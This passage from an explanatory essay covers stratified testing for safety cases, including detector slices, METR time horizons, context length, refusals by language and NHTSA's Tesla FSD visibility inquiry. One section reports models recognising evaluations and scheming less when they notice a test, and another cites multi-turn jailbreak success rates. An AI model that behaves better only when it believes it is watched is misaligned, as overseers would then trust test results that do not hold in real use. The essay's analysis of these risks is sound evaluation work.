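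RISC sensibly has engineers report the result for each condition and state when there are too few examples to support a conclusion. The 1,000 images included only two at night and three with glare, and the high-risk selection contained none of the glare images because more common conditions had higher scores. Hüger suggests reserving some places in the selection for each condition, which would have prevented this.

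### Confirming a weak stratum on fresh data

A large search, like any test of many strata, will find some on which the model did badly only by chance. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians under every condition, about two in 1,000 separate strata of 100 pedestrians each will show a miss rate of 20% or more. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes SliceLine's forerunner, Slice Finder, warns of this effect. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider such false discoveries unlikely, because SliceLine sets a minimum stratum size and people inspect the results. This argument is fair for datasets with millions of rows, but on BDD100k a minimum of 1% allows strata of only 22 pedestrians.

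Fresh data solves the problem because the engineer now tests one stratum chosen in advance and doesn't need to correct for the hundreds of others in the search. If the true miss rate is 10%, a new sample of 100 pedestrians will show a miss rate of 20% or more only about once in 500 samples. The new cases should come from other drives, so that they are independent of the first ones. People can also label this one stratum by hand, so that the result no longer depends on CLIP or the correction formula.

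Skipping this step can make a useless repair look successful. If the developer retrains the model and then tests the "20%" stratum on new images, its miss rate will probably fall to about 10% even if the retraining changed nothing. Testing the old model on the same new images would reveal this.

The same caution applies to methods that learn their own groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues form DOMINO's groups on one set of data and evaluate them on another. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) do the same when looking for kinds of input on which a language model is too confident or not confident enough. They also penalise very small neighbourhoods, because a search that can isolate single examples would report every random error as a separate region. If a group is described in words, the fresh cases should be chosen to match the description, as in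 the study by Johnson and colleagues. Otherwise, the test might confirm that the group is hard without showing that, say, snow is the reason.

### What it means to find nothing

A search that finds no weak stratum is much weaker evidence than one that finds and confirms a weakness. SliceLine can only combine conditions that are in the table. Both SliceLine and *HiBug2* (2025) skip small strata, and HiBug2 also limits how many conditions it combines. Methods that don't need condition labels, such as Spotlight, aren't limited to the conditions in a table, but they can still miss weaknesses. If a network doesn't use the difference between two kinds of input, it may represent them almost identically, and then Spotlight can't separate them. d'Eon and colleagues say that Spotlight can reveal a systematic error but can't prove that a model has none.

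A search that finds no weak strata is stronger evidence that none exist if the method usually finds those that do. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weak stratum, then runs a method that finds such strata 36% of the time, as DOMINO did in its trials. If the search finds none, the chance falls only to 39%, even if the method never raises a false alarm. With a method that finds 90% of them, it would fall to 9%. The developer can measure how often a method finds weaknesses by deliberately creating some, for example by training copies of the detector with almost no images of cyclists, and counting how many the search finds. These weaknesses should be as rare and as severe as the ones the safety case needs to rule out, since a method that finds large, obvious strata may still miss small ones.

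## Language models: results by task length, input length and language

The difficulty of a request to a language model has no standard unit, unlike fog, which engineers can measure by how far one can see through it. People also use the same model for very different work, from translating a letter to finding a fault in a large program. Researchers therefore have to find a usable parameter before they can make a stratified plot. The best known is the time a skilled person would need for the task.

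### Success against task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. The model usually takes much less time than people do.

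METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and software scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
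3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with human time along the bottom.
4. The horizons are the times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The formula in METR (2026) amounts to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the predicted success rate on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

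horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

This is the same kind of curve as the one for bridge cracks, except that it falls instead of rising.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.81, which fixes the rest of the curve.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
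|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but it shows that a 50% horizon of two hours is little assurance for someone who needs high reliability.

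A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length determines which tasks in this range the model can do.

### The figures for 2026

In January 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. METR had enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more.

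Shortly afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's task suite has few very long tasks and that the model could already do most of its tasks. Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

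The estimated horizons also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted logistic curve slope gently, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. Without them, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Leaving out the public tasks had a larger effect on the 50% horizon, cutting it to just over 7 hours. Most of that drop came from a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

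On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

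*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can tolerate that uncertainty, but it is a problem for a developer who has promised extra safeguards above a certain capability and so needs to know the level itself.

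Human time may also be a poor parameter over part of its range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for the models barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

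### Tasks of the same length

A model's success at a task may depend on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) do the company's own research tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time on checks of training runs but only 25% of the time on complex programming of the software that runs models, so the 46% figure doesn't describe either kind of work well. The two kinds of work may also differ in length, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the type of work.

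The ranking of models can change with the subject, as it did with haze and contrast. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower in software engineering (164 to 167).

METR designs its tasks to have clear instructions and results that software can check. Its November update added some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers to use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. The newest models were still rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch ran a similar test with its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2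 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

Faisal also describes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, who put the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, or about 5 and 11 hours respectively. Part of this gap may come from how task length is measured rather than from model performance. METR's human testers start a task without prior context, like a new contractor, whereas an employee who knows the code might finish the same job far sooner. A task that counts as 16 minutes inside a company could therefore count as several hours in METR's suite.

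### Rating the demands of a task

The time a human needs for a task combines every source of difficulty into one number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 18 scales for demands such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. Each scale has a written rubric that defines its levels, starting at 0 for no demand. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks, and 15 models then answered them.

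For each model and each scale, the researchers plot success against the level of demand. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. METR finds its 50% horizon the same way. To predict the result on a new question, a program rates the question's demands and feeds the 18 ratings into a random forest trained on the model's earlier results. These predictions are more accurate than those of methods that work directly from the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks missing from the training data.

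Microsoft Research, where some of the work was done, reports that the predictions are about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Judging that figure requires knowing how often the models succeed, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, predicting success every time will be right 80% of the time. The ratings can also reflect the blind spots of the model that produced them, just as CLIP and a pedestrian detector can fail on the same dark images. A developer could check for this by having experts rate a sample of questions, especially those closest to the use that the safety case covers.

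The method suits safety arguments in one respect, because its predictions can be tested. A developer can state the predicted success rate for a new kind of task, then run the task and publish both numbers.

### Longer inputs

Input length is much easier to measure than difficulty. Developers count it in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and advertise the largest number a model accepts, but a model can accept a long document without using it well.

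*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find one relevant sentence in a long text when the question shares few words with it, so that they cannot find the answer by matching words. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of questions correctly when the text was short and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its maximum input length. At that length, most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

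A longer text contains more distractions, so the drop could come from the content of the added text rather than its length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by padding the input while keeping the problem the same. Scores fell by 13.9% to 85%, depending on the model and task, even where the model could repeat the relevant passage word for word. They still fell when the padding was only blank space.

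These models are now old, and a developer would have to repeat the tests on a current one. The practical lesson will probably still apply, because input length is one of the few conditions that a developer can enforce for a language model. A program can count tokens and refuse or split an input that is too long, so an ODD could set a maximum length, much as it could set a minimum resolution for bridge photographs.

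Models also perform worse when a request is spread over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. Most benchmarks give all the instructions at once, but people who are still working out what they want tend to give them in pieces.

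### Refusals by language and conversation length

Safety evaluations often measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government testers from several countries gave two open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm.

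The reliability of the automatic graders also varied. If a grader misreads answers in Telugu more often than in English, the plot will show a gap between the languages even if the model treats them alike. Speakers of each language have to check a sample of the grades before anyone can interpret the bars. The plot also needs to show how often the model refuses harmless requests in each language, because a model that refused every request in Kiswahili would score perfectly on harmful ones.

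OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Cisco, 2025) tested eight open-weight models with single requests and with whole conversations. Testers obtained harmful answers in 26% to 93% of attempts over whole conversations, depending on the model, which was two to ten times the rate for single requests.

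That comparison changes more than length, because a tester in a long conversation can also react to the model's answers and make more attempts. To measure the effect of length alone, testers would place the same final request after harmless conversations of different lengths. Both results are useful, the first for assessing how the model responds to someone determined to misuse it and the second for assessing how it responds to an ordinary user late in a long conversation.

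### Arguing that a model cannot do something

The safety case for a pedestrian detector has to show that the detector performs well. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, often argue instead that a model performs too badly at something dangerous to cause a catastrophe. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the prominence of these inability arguments to the fact that developers discover many of the models' capabilities only after training.

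A cautious argument that a model is unable to do a task uses the upper end of the confidence interval, rather than the lower end used for a detector. For Opus 4.6, the relevant figure would therefore be 66 hours, not 12. The 50% point also isn't cautious when someone can try again after each failure. GPT-5's curve gives a 10% success rate on tasks of about 34 hours. That figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the suite, and retrying doesn't help on tasks where the model always fails. Even so, a developer who reports only the 50% horizon leaves out longer tasks that a persistent attacker might complete by retrying.

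The test also has to bring out the best the model can do. METR ran the same tasks with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the first scaffold and 6.0 with the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer with the second, at 164 minutes against 122, though the intervals were wide. The scaffold is therefore another test condition, but for this one the developer should report the result from the most favourable scaffold.

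METR (2025) used time horizons to assess the risks of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before their release. For GPT-5, it considered whether the model or its near successors could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. Considering successors is sensible when time horizons double within months, because a margin of two doublings lasts less than a year.

Evidence by condition is otherwise scarce in this literature. Published frontier safety cases are mostly sketches and templates. They describe tests a developer might run but contain no measured results by task length, input length, language or length of conversation. The worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also contains no such results, and uses evidence from existing research to show how the argument should fit together.

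Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to the sketches. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it survived its tests. Most frontier safety cases begin at deployment and rely on the developer having found nothing wrong. Stratified tests would make the search for problems more thorough, but wouldn't answer this objection.

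### Missing limits and missing thresholds

To fill in a stratified plot for a safety case, a developer needs a list of conditions and a required score for each, and neither exists for frontier models. A driverless car can stay off foggy roads, but a general-purpose model accepts whatever people type, and developers don't have to agree on what counts as inside its operational design domain (ODD). Lee and colleagues add that the model's behaviour changes with the wording of a prompt and with later training. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not learn that the model has changed, and its plot would then show results for the old version.

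Feakins and colleagues count setting derived safety requirements, such as a required score, among the most significant challenges. Pai could derive a maximum miss rate per image from aviation's limit on failures per flight hour. But there is no agreed limit on how often a language model may help with a weapon, so no required score can be marked on the plot.

One option for developers is to compare a model with what people already use and claim that it is no worse. Lee and colleagues accept this as reasonable where no ground truth exists, though the claim then depends on a baseline that nobody may have certified. They also propose linking each claim to live measurements, so that the safety case changes with the model.

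Another approach is to set the threshold on an outcome instead of a list of tasks. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold is met when AI progress runs at twice its fastest earlier sustained pace and automation of research plausibly explains the increase. This avoids having to choose representative tasks, but it produces a single aggregate that people can interpret differently. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had probably already met it.

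Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, and METR was free to say that redactions had occurred and which conclusions depended on them, but readers still can't see a plot of the data behind the conclusion.

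### Inputs that look like tests

Testing a language model may change how it behaves, because the model can pick up signs that a conversation is a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Whether an input looks like a test to the model is itself an input condition. Its effect is hard to measure because almost all the inputs in a test set look like tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases it takes for tests and 5% of the others. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If it never takes an input for a test in real use, the rate there is 5%, more than eight times as high.

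Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, in which extra training cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), the paper on that work, reports that the trained models also mentioned being tested more often. The researchers showed that this awareness itself reduces covert behaviour, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

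Sorting the transcripts by whether the model mentions a test only partly solves the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic tried to vary test recognition directly. According to its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test while keeping the scenario the same, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on test recognition, but it depends on the researchers having found the right internal activity. They can check the result against records of ordinary use, where the model has no test to recognise.

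## Evidence gathered after deployment

Once a system is in use, its developer can check whether the curves drawn before release were right. Suppose the safety case puts a pedestrian detector's miss rate in fog at 5%. After release, the developer labels recordings of 400 pedestrians that cars encountered in fog and finds that the detector missed 36 of them, or 9%. That is too many to blame on chance, so either the test images were easier than real fog or something has changed since the test. The overall miss rate might hardly have changed, because fog is rare.

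Labelling is the difficult part because a detector's output doesn't include the pedestrians it missed. A developer can run a component in shadow mode, where it processes live input without controlling the car, and compare its output with data from other sensors or with what the driver did. This doesn't reveal a pedestrian whom both the other sensors and the driver missed.

### Keeping a count for each situation

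*CUBICS*, which gives each situation its own guarantee, also describes how to update those guarantees as field data arrive:

1. Engineers choose the conditions that matter and divide the ODD into situations, one for each combination of values. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations.
2. For each situation, a program counts the successes *r*, such as pedestrians found, and the failures *s*.
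3. It converts the counts into three shares that add up to one: belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).
4. If the situation is unclear, it splits the observation. When the car puts the probability of rain at 20%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.2 failures to the rainy situation and 0.8 to the dry one.
5. It combines the situations into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs.

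The three shares come from subjective logic, a way of reasoning about probability that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence of failure. The expected success rate is belief plus half the uncertainty, unless engineers have a reason to choose a different fraction. For a single situation, the default of a half gives the same result as a Bayesian estimate that starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

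The study's test data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The raw recall is 0%, but one truck is too little evidence for such a definite figure. The study's method gives an expected recall of 33% and an uncertainty of 0.67, so an engineer can see that there is almost no evidence.

### A trial on recorded driving data

The researchers tried the method on a real detector, using recorded drives from BDD100K in place of field data. They grouped the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day and counted each labelled person as one trial.

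| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

Recall in fog at dawn or dusk seems inadequate, since the detector found only five of 22 pedestrians. *CUBICS* rightly describes the evidence for this situation as thin, but places it among those where recall seems adequate. If the true recall were 65%, the detector would find five or fewer of 22 pedestrians in only about one in 16,000 such samples. The 95% Wilson interval for recall is 10% to 43%. These figures assume that the 22 cases are independent, which they wouldn't be if most of the pedestrians stood together in one or two images. If the cases are independent, the developer already knows that the detector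 is worse in this fog, and needs more data only to find out how much worse.

The combined estimate had the same mean as the pooled one, 0.653, but about 21 times the uncertainty. The means had to match because the weights came from the same images, so the weighted sum reproduced the original total. The combined estimate would be lower for a fleet that drove more often in fog.

The factor of 21 depends heavily on how many situations the cases are divided into, which makes it less informative. A situation with *n* of the *N* cases has an uncertainty of about 2/*n* and a weight of *n*/*N*, so it adds roughly 2/*N* to the total whatever its size. Five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 situations, which alone would give about 15 times the pooled uncertainty. The rest of the factor comes from doubt about how often each situation occurs. Doubling the number of situations would roughly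 double the factor, even with the same evidence.

Making the uncertainty 21 times as large widens the margin of a 95% interval from about 0.6 percentage points to 2.8, which is less than five times as wide. If the images are a random sample of the driving that the safety case covers, the narrower margin is right for overall recall. The wider margin is a reasonable allowance for a mix of situations that may change, but a developer should present it as an allowance and not as a measurement.

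### When situations are mislabelled

To mimic faulty weather labels, the researchers also moved up to half of the results from clear days into another situation. Expected recall rose moderately on snowy nights, which had plenty of data. In fog at dawn or dusk, even a few wrong labels had a visible effect.

In the published counts, if 1% of the clear-day pedestrians were mislabelled as "fog, dawn or dusk", the number of cases in that category would rise from 22 to 64, and its expected recall would rise from 25% to 51%. If 5% were mislabelled, the expected recall would reach 61%, close to the recall for clear days.

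*CUBICS* reports that uncertainty increases with mislabelling, and concludes that mislabelling leads to a loss of detail rather than false confidence. That conflicts with its formula, in which uncertainty depends only on the number of cases. Adding 42 mislabelled pedestrians would make the estimate for fog wrong while cutting its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. The situations most sensitive to wrong labels contain the fewest cases, so a person can check every case in them.

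Splitting uncertain observations between conditions still leaves the estimates biased. Suppose recall is 90% in clear weather and 50% in fog, the two are equally common, and the car always assigns a probability of 80% to the true condition. The estimates will settle at 82% and 58%, however much data the car collects. An engineer who knows how often the labels are wrong could calculate the true values, as Gannamaneni and colleagues do for labels from CLIP.

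### Updating confidence while the system runs

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, links claims in the safety case to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Crossing a threshold counts as evidence against the linked claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes a rule for how much to lower confidence in the claim.

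One example is a detector of traffic cones in a driving simulator. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.7%. During the simulated drives, a monitor records a violation in any video frame where the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor converts the counts of good frames and violations into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and merges these with the existing confidence in the claim.

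Adding up the counts would make the monitor slow to react. Two violations in ten frames, added to the 2,440 earlier results, would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%. The rule therefore moves some belief to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs, and lets confidence recover gradually. This is useful for an alarm meant to prompt engineers to investigate, but the resulting number no longer estimates the detector's recall. Herd and Heinemann describe the rule as non-Bayesian.

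The threshold in the example is too loose for the claim. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in a claim based on 95.7% recall would keep rising. The monitor also counts a frame with no cones as good, so an empty road increases confidence in cone detection. Skipping empty frames and counting individual cones over a longer stretch would fix both problems. A developer would still need another way to find the missed cones, since the position of every cone is known only in simulation.

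Another approach avoids this need by monitoring the conditions instead of the detector's mistakes. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car that measures light, rain, fog and its own speed. A Bayesian network links these conditions to the probability that the object detector works correctly, and gives a safety estimate for that moment. In effect, the car looks up its current conditions in the stratified results, so any error in those results carries over into the estimate.

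They also refine the ODD's limits by learning rules from simulated drives. One learned rule appears to be backwards: for a fast car in heavy rain, it permits operation when visibility is below about 2,600 metres but forbids it when visibility is better. An engineer should review such rules before a car follows them.

### Crashes by lighting and manoeuvre

Crash records cover the whole vehicle and don't require anyone to label missed pedestrians, but they usually contain only crashes. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024, *Nature Communications*) compared 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with crashes of human-driven ones. It matched each automated-vehicle crash with five human-driven crashes at the same or a similar place, on the same kind of road, and controlled for day of the week and time of day.

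The results are odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means a condition was more common among the automated vehicles' crashes than among the matched human ones. The table also gives simple shares from a larger collection of crashes. Nearly half of the "automated" crashes in that collection involved driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise.

| Condition | Share of human-driven crashes | Share of automated and driver-assistance crashes | Matched odds ratio, automated only (95% interval) |
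|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 4.9% | 3.5% | 5.25 (2.55 to 10.79) |
| Rain | 5% | 11% | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.58) |

The odds ratio for turning was 1.99, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.78.

For both conditions in the table, the simple shares and the odds ratios point in opposite directions. For rain, the mix of systems explains much of this, because the share of crashes that happened in rain was about 14 percentage points higher for driver-assistance systems than for fully automated vehicles. The reversal at dawn and dusk is harder to explain, and it makes the large odds ratio less convincing.

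Matching by time of day adds to the doubt. Two crashes at the same hour can differ in recorded lighting because of the season, or because one person wrote "dusk" on the form and another wrote "dark". The ratio depends on the minority of matched sets in which the recorded lighting differs. If 3.5% of the 548 crashes happened at dawn or dusk, that is only about 19 crashes.

Abdel-Aty and Ding compared crashes only with other crashes, so their result can't show that crashes are 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk, as they describe it. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million kilometres by day and 6 at dusk, while automated vehicles have 1 by day and 3 at dusk. If both do the same share of their driving at dusk, the odds ratio is (3/1)/(6/4) = 2, even though the automated vehicles crash half as often as human drivers at dusk. The ratio shows that their advantage shrinks at dusk, which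 is useful to an engineer looking for a weak stratum, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous than human drivers.

The low ratio for rain also doesn't prove that the sensors work well in it. If operators kept their vehicles off the road in heavy rain, few would crash in it. Abdel-Aty and Ding say that a direct comparison isn't viable because the distances driven and the numbers of vehicles are so unequal.

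Other crash research gives some support to the finding about lighting. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* cites a comparison by Tu and colleagues, which found that automated vehicles on road tests adapted poorly to low light. Comparisons of cars with and without the same system are easier to interpret, such as the study that found no benefit from automatic pedestrian braking on unlit roads. Driverless cars can't be compared this way because they have no version without the system.

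### The US inquiry into reduced visibility

A regulator can investigate a single condition without first knowing the crash rate. In October 2024, NHTSA began an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) because of four crashes in reduced visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise. By March 2026 there were nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

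The inquiry concerns the part of FSD that is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system in 2021, when it began phasing out radar. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

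These findings matter for any safety argument that relies on handing control to a person in poor visibility. The nine crashes are good evidence that the warning can fail in ordinary glare and fog, and that a supervising driver doesn't always compensate when it does, though they can't show how often the warning fails.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and is the step that typically precedes a recall. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that investigators were also checking whether six other crashes were related.

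In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the severity of each condition (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). This amounts to a request for a stratified plot. The agency also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the warning system, and how often that system was right and wrong. NHTSA excludes ordinary rain and darkness from the inquiry's definition of reduced visibility, on the grounds that wipers and headlights can deal with them.

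The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It quotes a Tesla post that says "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to take over in fog, regardless of the limits the engineers intended.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article, reports that the inquiry was still open in early December.

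Other US inquiries also centre on one condition. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the agency is investigating driver-assistance software after five crashes into stopped vehicles, the hazard in Salay and colleagues' calculation. An inquiry can begin without a crash. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, supported by three video links. The agency opened it for review in October, with four reported incidents and no collisions.

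False alarms can also prompt investigations. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency ended its investigation in July because the cars had shown little hazard to drivers. This doesn't mean that unnecessary braking was rare, since a car can brake unnecessarily many times without causing a crash.

### Crash counts without mileage

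To calculate a crash rate for a condition, an analyst needs the number of crashes and the exposure, which is how far the vehicles drove in that condition. Suppose cars using a driver-assistance system drove 5 billion miles in total and had nine crashes in reduced visibility. If 1% of those miles were in reduced visibility, the rate would be one crash per 5.6 million miles. If the share were 0.1%, the rate would be ten times as high, at one per 560,000 miles. NHTSA's inquiry into FSD may not establish the rate in reduced visibility, because the agency asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility.

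Overall crash counts are also hard to interpret without data on how much a system was used. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes of Teslas with driver assistance in July 2026, the most in any month. The system may have become worse, or more people may have used it over longer distances.

Reporting is also uneven. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The fatal crash in the inquiry happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later. Outsiders have even less information, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

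Under-reporting does the most harm when its rate varies between input conditions. If a company's software recognises fog in only half of its fog crashes, a plot of crashes by weather will make fog look half as dangerous as it is. Comparisons between companies can mislead in a similar way, because a company that examines every recording will report more crashes in fog than one that waits for complaints.

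The developer can fill most of these gaps. A car already records its position and the time, which an analyst can combine with weather records and the sun's angle to estimate the distance driven in fog, rain and low sun. People can then label a random sample of recordings from each condition. The sample includes pedestrians the detector found as well as those it missed, so the developer can measure recall directly, without waiting for crashes.

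### When an update changes the model

Field results are specific to the software version that produced them. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to its visibility warning might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its inquiry, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Without that information, an analyst can't tell whether a drop in crashes after some date is due to the update, the season or chance.

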